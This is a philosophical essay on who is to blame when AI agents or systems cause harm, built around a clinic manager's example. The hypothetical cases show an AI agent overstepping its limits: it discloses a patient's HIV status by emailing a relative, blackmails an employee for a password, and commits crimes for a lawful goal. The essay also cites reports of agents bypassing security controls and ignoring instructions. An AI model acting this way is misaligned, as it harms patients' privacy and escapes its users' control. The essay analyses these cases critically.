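The gap argument is much stronger for an agent than for the leaflet the manager read and posted. Suppose she asks an agent to reduce missed appointments and connects it to the clinic's booking system and email. The agent works out that patients turn up more often when a relative reminds them. It emails a reminder to one patient's brother, who is listed as an emergency contact, and the email reveals that the patient is being treated for HIV. The patient had told nobody. The manager did not ask for this, never saw the email, and learns of it from the patient's complaint.

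*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a case in which a user sets a lawful objective and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. The agent might hire people through a freelance platform who don't know what they are contributing to. One site, RentAHuman, already lets agents hire people, and an agent has used it to find someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. According to Krook, an agent can depart from its user's prompt because its aims don't match the user's, because it makes a mistake or invents a fact, or because an outsider covertly gives it instructions. When several agents pass work to one another, it is also hard to trace which one went wrong.

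Sparrow's elimination can be repeated for the clinic's email:

| Candidate | Why blame for the email seems unfair | What would weaken the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | She set a harmless goal and did not foresee the method | She had ignored a warning about giving agents access to patient records |
| The developer | It could not predict what the agent would do with this clinic's records | It had seen similar disclosures in testing and released the agent without a warning |
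| The clinic | It approved a product with a good record for routine office work | It had no rules about which records an agent could open |
| The agent | It cannot suffer punishment or justify what it did | Evidence that it is a moral agent after all |

The first three excuses hold only if the facts are as innocent as they appear in the middle column. Krook attributes the gap to the fact that nobody has complete control of an agent. But people do not have complete control of their employees or dogs either, and they still answer for how they manage them. Khomkhunsorn argues that partial or indirect control is enough for blame, and that anyone who uses AI where lives are plainly at risk can foresee the danger. Appointment reminders do not plainly put lives at risk, so the manager's ignorance is easier to excuse than a general's would be. It will become harder to excuse if it becomes well known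 that agents often misuse records.

### If control matters for credit, it matters for blame

Suppose instead that the agent notices that most missed appointments fall on days when the local bus does not run, so it moves them and attendance rises. The manager deserves little credit, because the idea was not hers and she did nothing to guide the agent towards it. But emailing the brother was not her idea either. If her lack of control removes credit for moving the appointments, it seems that it should also remove blame for the email. She would then deserve neither, which contradicts the claim that AI users lose the credit and keep the blame. The achievement gap is the counterpart of the responsibility gap for credit, and someone who accepts one because the user lacked control has a reason to accept the other.

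Porsdam Mann and colleagues can answer the charge of inconsistency, because they attribute the loss of credit to missing effort, talent or sacrifice, not to a lack of control. The manager could have had enough control for both credit and blame but lost the credit because she did so little. But this answer does not refute the gap argument's claim that she had too little control to deserve blame.

Another defence is that blame and credit require different kinds of control. The manager deserves blame for the email if she could have prevented it, by keeping the agent out of the contact records, and had a duty to do so. She could also have prevented the agent from moving the appointments, but merely letting a good thing happen earns little credit. This seems right as long as she had some reason to think about the records. If she had none, she could have prevented the email only by luck, and blaming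 her would be unfair. The asymmetry therefore holds for careless users, which is all the thesis needs, but the phrase "keeps the blame" can wrongly suggest that it also holds for careful users who were unlucky.

### Blaming the AI system itself

There would be no gap if the AI system itself could take the blame. The philosopher Christian List thinks an AI system could in principle be a moral agent that meets the knowledge and control conditions. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) build on List's work. They leave open whether any AI system deserves blame and ask whether blaming one could still do some good. They consider systems that are agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they represent the world, have goals, and can act on those representations and goals.

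Altehenger and Menges consider several uses of blame in turn. They reject retribution as a reason to blame present AI systems, because these systems probably have no painful experiences and it is hard to see how blame would frustrate their desires. They also doubt that retribution is valuable in the first place. Blame could improve a system's behaviour if its developers built it to learn from criticism.

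Other uses of blame depend much less on the system. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn the car stand up for themselves, show others what standards they hold, and start a discussion about how such cars should behave. They can do all this even if the car understands none of it, just as people can condemn slaveholders who died long ago. The car's owner can also stop relying on it, which is a form of blame under T. M. Scanlon's theory that blaming someone means revising one's relationship with them.

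Altehenger and Menges conclude from this that there is a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They add that the usual objection to blaming the innocent, that it hurts people who do not deserve it, seems not to apply when the target cannot be hurt.

Blaming the agent would do little for the patient whose brother now knows his diagnosis, because an agent that cannot suffer cannot be punished for what it did. It also cannot properly answer for it. Altehenger and Menges concede that current systems, including chatbots, cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions, and that it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness. The patient could protest just as well by blaming the clinic or the developer, which can change how the agent works. Blaming the system could also let a real culprit escape. Altehenger and Menges accept this risk and say that people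 should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. Danaher warns that companies might design robots to attract blame so that the companies themselves could avoid it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents subject to sanctions without settling whether they are conscious. The model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owners do not appear, without anyone having to believe that the ship has a mind. A court could likewise seize the funds of an AI agent that has outlived its owner. This could secure compensation for a victim, but it is a form of liability and does not settle who, if anyone, is to blame. It would also add little in the clinic's case, because the patient knows whom to sue.

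These proposals show that people might have good reasons to express blame towards the agent, or to take its money, even if it does not deserve blame, but none of them shows that it does.

### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having, though most writers on the subject treat them as a problem. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all, as when a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. People who make such choices often suffer for it, and others may blame them unfairly for what they chose. Passing the choice to a colleague only moves the burden to them. A machine can make the choice without distress, but people get the full relief only if they stop looking for someone to hold responsible for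 the result.

Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to believe are reliable and can take account of the moral trade-offs. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide up a budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for choosing to delegate, but replies that this choice can be blameless, and that nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice anyway. But if that is right, the managers would not be to blame even if they had divided the budget themselves, and delegating mainly spares them the distress.

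The argument does not help the manager with her leaflet, because there was a correct dose and she could have had someone look it up. It might help her if she had used a system to decide which of two very ill patients got the last appointment of the day. Danaher acknowledges that people could pass off ordinary decisions as tragic ones to escape responsibility.

### Blame for the harm and blame for using the system

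Some harms are nobody's fault and leave no responsibility gap. Khomkhunsorn gives the example of an attentive driver, within the speed limit, who kills a pedestrian who has suddenly run into the road. The death is terrible, but nobody looks for a missing wrongdoer. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. Society bears the loss. A gap exists only if there is some reason to think that somebody ought to be to blame, and it is hard to say what that reason could be when everyone involved has taken proper care. The people involved are no more culpable when AI does the harm, though it may feel different because the system seems to have chosen it.

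In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) accepts that responsibility gaps arise with AI but denies that they are new or worse than what came before, since human practices of blame were already deeply flawed. She would rather focus on the people and agendas behind AI. Matthias has moved in a similar direction, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

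Even where the gap argument succeeds, it shows only that people are not to blame for a particular outcome. They may still have been wrong to use the system. Matthias makes this distinction in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings but that this is "a different point". Sparrow's argument depends on the distinction. He concludes that it would be unethical to deploy weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do, so an officer who knowingly deployed one would be doing wrong even if he could not be blamed for each death that followed. Commanders who arm children likewise do wrong before any child fires a shot. The manager may therefore not be to blame for revealing her patient's diagnosis but still be at fault for connecting an agent to his records without finding out what it could do with them.

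## The view that users answer for what they chose to delegate

Philosophers who deny that AI creates a responsibility gap look at what people decided before the system acted. If the clinic manager was careless in connecting an agent to her patient's records, she may be to blame for the resulting harm, no matter how independently the agent acted.

### Whether a machine's independence excuses anyone

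In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out how it might go wrong. She cannot control or predict what it does, and it injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was negligent, reckless or malicious.

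People who believe in responsibility gaps therefore need to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the harm but blameless if an autonomous one did. Königs finds it unclear what such conduct could be, since carelessness is blameworthy and proper care blameless with either kind of machine. A believer in gaps might point to ignorance. A crane operator who does not know how the crane moves has probably failed to read the manual, whereas perhaps nobody can find out how a learning machine will behave. But unavoidable ignorance is a reason to keep the machine away from dangerous work, and someone who disregards that reason is careless too.

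Königs allows that responsibility gaps might exist but sees little reason to fear them. If careless users stay blameworthy, others can still fairly criticise them, demand compensation and support their punishment. Users would then still have an incentive to be careful, despite the common worry that gaps would remove it.

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates any gap. In Danaher's summary of the argument, there is no gap if the harm traces back to a person who deserves blame, and none if it does not, because then the demand for a culprit is mistaken. In allowing the second possibility, Tigard concedes much to Matthias and Sparrow, whose main claim was that nobody would be to blame.

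*Mele's Digital Zygote* quotes Tigard's further proposal that, after a harm, people can take measures against designers, programmers or users, or correct the technology. The paper objects that correcting a faulty system does not stop developers from releasing unsafe ones. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people often lack full knowledge and control of what they do, and argues that if this were enough to remove responsibility, human responsibility would make no sense either. It adds that Tigard never clearly explains what justifies the practice of blaming. Its own justification is that blame helps make people more responsible. On this view, blaming the manager would be worthwhile if it taught her, and others in her job, to find out what an agent can open before they connect it.

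### Supervising a system or using it as an instrument

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a limited kind. They pursue goals and follow rules, but people set the goals, supervise the work and can step in. Nyholm compares them to a child recruited by an adult to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery and would give orders if it went off course. People who work with a robot are likewise responsible for what they and the robot do together, unless the robot appeared on the battlefield from nowhere.

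In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts these verdicts but denies that people and AI systems act together, as two friends on a walk do and two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. Köhler argues that current AI lacks the capacities that acting together requires, and that people use it as an instrument, as they use animals. A shepherd answers for the damage a sheepdog does to a neighbour's flock, even though the dog chose which way to run. Khomkhunsorn reports that Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold in joint work that AI has not fundamentally changed the established ways of assigning responsibility.

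Both accounts need a way to divide responsibility when several people share control of a system. In Nyholm's example, the traveller chooses where a self-driving car goes and the company decides how it drives. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands roughly how it works, but does not say how to weigh the answers. At the clinic, the manager could have switched the agent off, while the developer had shaped how it did its tasks and knew far more about it.

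Nobody was watching when the agent wrote to the brother, which is a problem for any account based on supervision. Nyholm counts commanders as supervising a robot if they would stop using it once it performed badly. That kind of supervision helps only after the first harm. If the manager is to blame for the email, it must be because of something she did earlier.

### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders who cannot control which targets an autonomous weapon attacks still control whether anyone faces the risk of its mistakes. He uses a demanding definition of control. A person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

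- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation;
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this definition, the manager did not control the email to the brother, because in similar situations the agent might have written to a sister or to nobody. She did control whether an agent that might write to somebody had access to her patients' records. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, as opposed to a particular one. He imagines a killer who uses a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

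The killer intends harm and someone is certain to die, but Himmelreich's other example involves no bad intention. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision, even though the intended result was the opposite, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. Control over a risk is thus enough to make someone answerable, while blame depends on whether they were right to take it.

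This is a weak kind of control. Himmelreich describes the commander's probabilistic outcome as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which is bound to be true once the weapon is in use, so controlling that outcome amounts to deciding whether to deploy the weapon. But someone can still demand reasons for that decision, and this is enough for Himmelreich to show that lack of control does not excuse the commander.

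Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular bombing, people are responsible only for what they control, and the commander is responsible for that bombing. He avoids the conflict by holding the commander responsible for the risk instead of the bombing. Other philosophers think people can be responsible for a harm they did not control if it resulted from a choice they did control. Philosophers call this tracing.

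### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Road accidents are a familiar example of tracing. Khomkhunsorn compares two drivers who each kill a pedestrian while too impaired to control the car. One had been drinking, and the other had swallowed a drug that someone secretly put in his drink. Only the drunk driver is to blame, because he made a choice that he could see was dangerous. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not know that a seizure would happen on that journey, but knew that one might and chose to drive.

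For the clinic's email, tracing goes as follows:

1. Identify what did the harm. It was the message to the patient's brother.
2. Ask whether the manager controlled it at the time. She did not, because the agent wrote and sent it without her.
3. Look for an earlier choice that she did control and that made the harm possible. She had given the agent access to emergency contacts and let it send email without approval.
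4. Ask what she knew, or should have known, when she made that choice. She may never have heard of an agent doing this, but people who handle medical records should know that a message to the wrong person can reveal an illness.
5. Ask whether the choice was wrong in view of that risk. It probably was, because she could have limited the agent to appointment times and patients' own addresses at almost no cost.
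6. Check that the harm was of the kind that made the choice wrong. Privacy was the reason to restrict access, and the email violated it. If the agent had instead overloaded the phone system and delayed an urgent call, her carelessness about privacy would not explain why she was to blame.

Here the earlier fault was giving a system broad powers. Other such faults are using an unreliable system for a risky task, such as asking for drug doses from a system that often invents figures, and skipping a check, as the manager did when she only skimmed her leaflet. These choices affect one another, since a good check can make an unreliable system safe to use and narrow powers can make a skipped check harmless.

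Tracing most often fails at step 4. The philosopher Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, a manager who lays off his staff callously. Jeff is callous because he decided at fifteen to become a jerk, since jerks seemed popular. He could hardly have foreseen then how that decision would affect employees decades later. With AI users, we seldom need to trace responsibility back so far. The clinic manager decides each working day to leave the agent connected, so anything she has learned since installing it counts toward what she could have foreseen.

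The handbook chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion. Sparrow thought that a child's independence could leave nobody to blame for what the child did. According to the chapter, most people would probably blame an officer who gives a child a gun if the child then kills civilians, because the officer knowingly started something he could not control. That seems right about the officer. But arming a child is a grave wrong even before anyone is killed, unlike setting up appointment reminders, so the comparison helps only where using the system was already a mistake.

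Users can earn credit in the same way. Suppose the manager had tried several agents for a month and picked the one that was best at finding patterns in attendance. If it later discovered that patients missed appointments on days without a bus, she would deserve some credit for the discovery because she had chosen the agent carefully. She would deserve little if she had taken the first agent on offer.

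### Four versions of the leaflet

In each of the following versions, the clinic publishes a leaflet with a wrong dose and a patient who follows it falls ill.

**A harmful instruction.** The clinic sells a painkiller, and the manager tells the system to recommend more tablets than is safe so that patients will buy more. Although the system works out the number and the wording, she is to blame without any tracing, because she aimed at an unsafe dose. Her request would have been wrong even if the system had refused it.

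**A harmless instruction with a known risk.** The manager wants an accurate leaflet that covers children. The developer's guide warns that the system often gets children's doses wrong, but she posts the leaflet without having anyone check those lines. She is to blame because she used the system for this job and skipped the check. If she had read the warning, she was reckless. If she never opened the guide, she was negligent, and her failure to read it is what Holly Smith calls a benighting act.

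A harmless instruction can carry a risk that the user could not have known about. The clinic uses the system only to turn a pharmacist's dosing tables into plain-language leaflets. After a pharmacist has checked several hundred leaflets against the tables and found no mistakes, the clinic lets the system publish them unread. The developer then installs a new version unannounced, and it misreads a decimal point. The error can be traced back to the manager's decision to stop reading the leaflets, but she had good grounds for it.

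The manager did know that software can fail. Himmelreich thinks it is trivial for a commander to foresee that an autonomous weapon might hit the wrong target, and the handbook chapter says that users have a duty to consider what kinds of harm a system could do. But if such general knowledge were enough for blame, careful drivers would be at fault in every crash they were in. It is enough to make the manager answer for relying on the system, and here she can justify that choice. The developer knew about the change and may not be able to justify its own conduct. If the developer could not have discovered the fault either, there may be nobody to blame, and the chapter accepts that unforeseeable harm can leave a gap in responsibility. The verdict changes if the manager knew that the developer often replaced versions without notice, because she should then have kept up occasional checks.

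A pharmacist checks each figure against a standard reference, and a colleague reads the leaflet through. Both miss a line giving the dose as two tablets when it should be one for the stronger tablet. If competent reviewers would have thought this check sufficient, neither the reviewers nor the manager deserves blame for the mistake, because careful people sometimes overlook things. The manager would deserve blame if she left the leaflet online after learning of the error. If the pharmacist had sixty leaflets to check in an hour, whoever set that workload would be at fault.

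### How criminal law treats people who act through others

Solicitation is the crime of asking or encouraging another person to commit a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, the person who asks must want the crime to happen. A manager who asked a nurse to poison a patient, and meant it, would be guilty of solicitation even if the nurse refused. But the Code's definition requires that the request be made to "another person", so it does not readily cover a request to an AI system. A prosecutor might instead have to argue that the user was attempting the crime herself.

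Innocent agency applies when someone commits a crime through a person who is not responsible, such as a small child or somebody they have deceived. The law then treats the first person as the one who carried out the act. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a woman gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's young son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the dose herself.

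This case bears closely on AI systems that choose their own means. The mother had not planned on the boy's involvement, but she intended the death and supplied the poison. A user who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is in a similar position, even if the agent invents a method the user would never have thought of. The doctrine also shows that instructions can matter more for guilt than for authorship, since someone who directs an innocent agent is treated as having done the act, while someone who commissions a portrait is not treated as its painter.

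The doctrine covers fewer cases when the instruction was harmless, because the person who gave it must still have a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code holds people accountable for what they cause an "innocent or irresponsible person" to do only if they have the mental state the crime requires. The manager who wanted fewer missed appointments did not intend to reveal a diagnosis, so she would not be guilty of a crime that required that intention. For a crime that requires only recklessness or negligence, a prosecutor would have to examine how she set up the agent, much as in tracing.

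Suppose a user asks an agent to steal a password, and the agent gets it by blackmailing an employee. The doctrine of innocent agency would treat the user as having committed the theft, but responsibility for the blackmail, which the user did not intend, depends on what the user foresaw. A responsible adult's free and informed decision to commit a crime would normally break the causal link between the instruction and the harm. On the usual view, an AI agent is not a responsible adult, so its decisions need not break that link, however sophisticated its reasoning.

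### Blame for the risk and blame for the harm

Even when tracing reveals a fault, the fault may be only that the manager was wrong to take a risk. Whether she deserves extra blame because a patient fell ill is a question of moral luck, a term that goes back to the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what is beyond their control, but they also tend to blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian more than one who swerves onto an empty pavement. These beliefs conflict if only chance separated the two drivers.

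Some philosophers accept moral luck and hold that results can increase blame. Khoury, who thinks people are blameworthy only for what they will, would blame both drivers equally. Zimmerman holds that the driver who kills is responsible for more things, including a death, but is no more blameworthy than the other.

Zimmerman's position seems the most plausible for AI users. On this view, the manager is responsible for the patient's injury, but her character and conduct are no worse than those of an equally careless manager whose leaflet happened to be right. The injured patient may still be owed an apology that other patients are not. The same dispute arises for drunk drivers, so it gives no special reason to excuse people who use AI.

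It does affect the credit–blame asymmetry, which concerns blame for bad results. If blame is for creating a risk, a manager who posts unchecked doses deserves it even when the leaflet helps everyone who reads it. She is unlikely to be criticized, though, because nobody has a reason to ask how the leaflet was produced.

### How much checking is enough

For some work, users should check everything. A lawyer can look up a citation in a couple of minutes, so courts that sanctioned lawyers for filing invented ones were asking for little extra work. Other checks become harder to justify as systems improve. Suppose a pharmacist needs 20 minutes to check a leaflet and never misses an error. If one leaflet in 50 contains a wrong dose, each error takes about 17 hours to find. If one in 5,000 does, each takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. That could still be worthwhile for a drug that is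 deadly at twice the normal dose, but hardly for a mild skin cream. A real pharmacist would also struggle to stay attentive through thousands of correct leaflets.

Reading the output may not be the best protection against serious harm. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated 23 kinds of failure by AI agents. They tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61), and they rated bypassing security controls and exposing sensitive information as the most serious. These were the users' impressions, not a test of what they could detect, and only one of the 14 people who rated information exposure had experienced it. But if the impressions are right, the most important precaution is to decide, before the agent starts work, what it can open and what it can send without approval.

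Users do not always choose that remedy. Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the agent's instructions as a long-term fix (36% of their proposals). Yet in 13% of the failures reported in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues also analysed, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. Telling the clinic's agent to respect privacy would be a weaker safeguard than denying it access to the contact records.

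The study also suggests that people can forget risks they have met. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this sort, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After they read examples, each of the 23 kinds was familiar to at least some participants from their own experience. A manager might likewise know of a danger but not think of it when she connects an agent. A warning on the screen where she grants access would make it much harder for her to say she could not have foreseen the harm.

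Users may need to take just as much care with more reliable agents. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as agents got better at following instructions, users may have become used to giving them larger and more complex tasks. A mistake in a larger task can affect more people before anyone notices it.

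Himmelreich holds that people must try harder to foresee harm when the stakes are high and when their role involves deciding for others. Both conditions apply to the clinic. It could reasonably have a pharmacist read every leaflet on a high-risk drug and one in twenty of the rest, and go back to reading all of them after an update. It could also print a number for patients to call if a dose looks wrong. One Reddit user complained that supervising an agent took longer than doing the work by hand. If these measures take longer than writing the leaflets by hand, the manager should do that instead.

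## The view that users can be responsible without being at fault

In one version of the clinic's story, a pharmacist and a colleague checked the leaflet properly but missed a wrong dose, so the manager was not to blame when a patient fell ill. Suppose the manager writes to the patient to say only this. The letter would be accurate, but most people would think badly of her for sending it.

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will tell him he is not to blame, yet they would find it strange if he felt no worse about the death than they did. Tracing cannot explain this, because there is no earlier fault to trace the death to. Several philosophers have tried to explain what people in the driver's position owe, and some apply their answers to AI.

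### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem to misunderstand something about being a parent.

Goetze calls the tie between the parents and the spilled gravy moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where a person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Parents have shaped how their child behaves, and employees belong to the company whose actions they may regret. The lorry driver is entangled with his past self, because he cannot be sure what he might have done differently. The relevant part of a person's identity, such as being a parent, then gives them a reason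 to take on some of the duties a culprit would have had. That reason amounts to an obligation when the entanglement is close, but other considerations can outweigh it when the entanglement is loose.

Goetze writes mainly about computing professionals, who choose the training data and decide when training is complete. But the argument extends to people who use AI systems, since they decide what inputs a system receives. The clinic manager chose the task, wrote the request and decided where the leaflet would appear. So even though she is not to blame, she might owe the patient an apology, an account of what happened, compensation, and changes to prevent another error.

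The account works less well when the facts are clear. Everyone at the clinic knows that the system wrote the wrong line, two people missed it and the manager posted it. If unclear boundaries create the tie, a thorough inquiry should weaken it, yet the patient's claim to an apology is just as strong afterwards. Goetze could reply that some uncertainty remains after any inquiry, as it does for the lorry driver. A simpler explanation for the patient's claim is that the manager published the leaflet as the clinic's own advice.

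Goetze also holds that a tie is stronger the more important it is to a person's identity. Taken literally, this means that a manager who cares little about her job would bear less responsibility. It seems better to judge her responsibility by the role she holds than by how much it means to her.

### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility could be a "normative power", an ability to change what people owe one another just by communicating the intention to do so. Consent and promises work this way. A patient who consents to surgery makes it permissible, and a friend who promises to help with a house move creates a duty to help. The manager could tell the patient that she will answer for the leaflet, and from then on she would owe answers.

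Kiener developed the idea in response to a bolder proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who suggested that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that such a promise is useless if the commander is not at fault, because being willing to accept blame cannot make it fitting. The promise is also unnecessary if the commander is at fault, since others can blame them without it.

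In Kiener's view, people can take on answerability, the duty to explain the harm. It can bring further duties to apologise, to find out how the victim is doing and to take precautions. People can take on answerability before or after the harm, but only if they had some part in developing or using the system, because a stranger's offer to answer for the harm would be meaningless or even insulting.

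The argument that this power exists builds on David Owens's theory of promises. According to Owens, promises serve people's interest in having authority over what others must do, since someone who receives a promise can hold the other person to it or release them from it. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. The patient wants the manager to owe an explanation, not just happen to give one, and wants to decide when the manager has done enough. This authority gives the patient an active part in what follows the injury.

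One might object that the patient's need creates these duties by itself, so the manager's declaration adds nothing. Kiener replies that a general duty to help people in need gives the patient no claim on any particular person, and that an apology makes sense only from someone who is responsible. When a system has many makers and users, a declaration also lets the victim know whom to ask. That point is convincing, but it matters less at a small clinic, where the patient already knows whom to ask. It is also hard to believe that the manager owed no explanation until she volunteered one. Kiener can answer this, because the same book defends "strict moral answerability", a duty to answer for harm even without being at fault. The manager could have that duty without declaring anything.

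### Responsibility through a chosen relationship

An employer who did nothing wrong can still be vicariously liable. In *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility*, Vacek and Pascucci combine legal theory with moral philosophy to explain how this can be justified. (Daniela Vacek published some of this work under the name Glavaničová.) They emphasise that the responsible party chose to enter into a relationship with whoever helped to cause the harm. They also draw on T. M. Scanlon's notion of substantive responsibility, which concerns what people owe one another rather than what their actions reveal about them. Choosing to have others work for you can mean bearing some of the burden when they do harm, even if hiring them was sensible.

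In *Vicarious liability* (2022), the same two philosophers apply the model to AI systems with design defects. They propose two ways to make the manufacturer liable. The narrower one fits easily into existing law, while the wider one covers more cases but would require the law to change. They think the model also offers insights into the moral responsibility gap.

Extending the model to users is a small further step, because the manager and the clinic also chose to use the system. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman 2021) places legal liability on deployers. The moral counterpart would be a duty to see that the patient gets treatment and does not lose money. This duty suits the clinic better than the manager, because she publishes leaflets on its behalf. If the clinic required her to use the system, she did not choose the relationship.

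AI systems fit the model imperfectly. An employer usually answers for a wrong that an employee has committed. If an AI system is not a moral agent, it did nothing wrong by printing the dose, so the clinic has no wrong to answer for. A moral version of the model therefore requires that people can answer for harm a system causes even when nobody has done wrong, and the comparison with employers does not establish that.

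None of the three accounts treats the manager as blameworthy, but they differ about when she would owe the patient something:

| Account | What ties her to the harm | What she owes | What would weaken or remove the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goetze | Her choices are mixed up with the system's behaviour, and publishing leaflets is part of her role | Apology, explanation, compensation, changes to the process | A looser connection between her role and the leaflet |
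| Kiener, on taking responsibility | She was involved and declares that she will answer for the leaflet | Explanation, and often an apology, follow-up and precautions | Her silence, or the patient's decision to release her |
| Vacek and Pascucci, extended to users | She chose to put the system to work | Mainly compensation | An order from the clinic to use the system |

### Credit without effort

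If responsibility for harm can pass to a user who was not at fault, credit may be able to pass to a user who made no effort. Goetze accepts something like this for developers, holding that responsibility for harm and for good "stand or fall together". People may praise the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger from a wild animal without any command. Developers whose systems do good are likewise entitled to some credit, as proud parents are. By the same reasoning, a manager who would have to apologise for a wrong dose could take some credit for a helpful leaflet that took her five minutes. That conclusion conflicts with the premise that credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice.

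In a lecture, *AI and the gaps on the bright side of responsibility*, Vacek (2026) accepts that achievement gaps are a real concern but argues that people can fill them. Vacek applies the ideas of collective, vicarious and proxy responsibility to good results. A collective achievement belongs to a group, as a successful operation belongs to the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses. A profile of Vacek for the ESET Science Award, a Slovak prize, describes AI as an essentially collaborative project. On that view, the developer's engineers, the pharmacist and the manager might share the credit for a good leaflet. A person has a vicarious achievement through someone else's success, as when a coach shares in a runner's win.

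Vacek concedes that filling the gaps means stretching these concepts beyond their standard boundaries. Collective achievement has to be stretched considerably, because a surgical team works towards a shared goal, whereas the engineers had never heard of the clinic. Vicarious achievement raises a different problem, because the coach can share in a win only if the runner achieved something. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AI systems can achieve things themselves. Its example is the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which it says had the essential features of an achievement on Gwen Bradford's theory. If that is right, the manager might share in the system's achievement, but most of the credit would belong to the system. It is also doubtful that producing a routine leaflet is difficult enough to count as an achievement.

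Kiener limits the argument about taking responsibility to harm and doubts that it extends to good results. There is good reason for this doubt, because the manager who takes responsibility for a harm accepts a burden to meet the patient's need, while no patient needs her to gain credit. So if people can take on burdens in this way but not credit, good and bad results still differ.

Even if some credit passes to users, this would not refute *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, which concerns the credit and blame that people deserve for what they did. A manager who took proper care owes an apology for the wrong dose but deserves no blame for it. Similarly, a manager who made no effort can accept a patient's thanks on the clinic's behalf without having earned praise for the writing. But she cannot accept the thanks when a leaflet works and disown the next one when it does harm.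 Goetze warns that computing professionals may exploit unclear responsibility in this way.

### Whether victims need someone to blame

A patient who fell ill after following the leaflet may want treatment, money for lost wages, an explanation, an apology and assurance that it will not happen again. A blameless clinic can provide all of these. Kiener adds that somebody's duty to explain the injury to the patient marks it as more than a natural misfortune for an insurance company to process.

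The apology is the hardest to get right. Apologising usually implies that one was responsible, so a faultless manager may seem to admit carelessness. If she says only that she is sorry it happened, she may seem evasive. She can reduce both risks by saying specifically that the clinic published a wrong dose, that the patient trusted it and fell ill as a result, and that two people had checked the page and missed the mistake.

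This will not satisfy a patient who wants someone punished, and Kiener accepts that answerability leaves that gap open. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks whether a future in which nobody could be blamed for harm caused by AI would be so bad. The answer depends partly on what blame is for. On some of the theories that Gogoshin surveys, to blame a wrongdoer is to demand reasonable regard from them or to protest against the attitude behind the wrong. If the manager and the reviewers took proper care, they gave the patient the regard they owed and showed no bad attitude to protest against. The patient may still be angry, but is not being denied a culprit.

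The case is different if somebody was careless. A clinic that apologises and pays quickly may hope that nobody asks how the error got through. A duty to explain helps, because an honest explanation would reveal, for example, that the pharmacist had too many leaflets to check. Whoever set that workload should still be blamed, even if the manager has apologised.

Taking responsibility may also prevent later harm. Gogoshin reports Daniel Dennett's view that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain more control and become less likely to have further accidents. A manager who treats the wrong dose as her problem may notice that the leaflet's layout makes the two tablet strengths easy to confuse.

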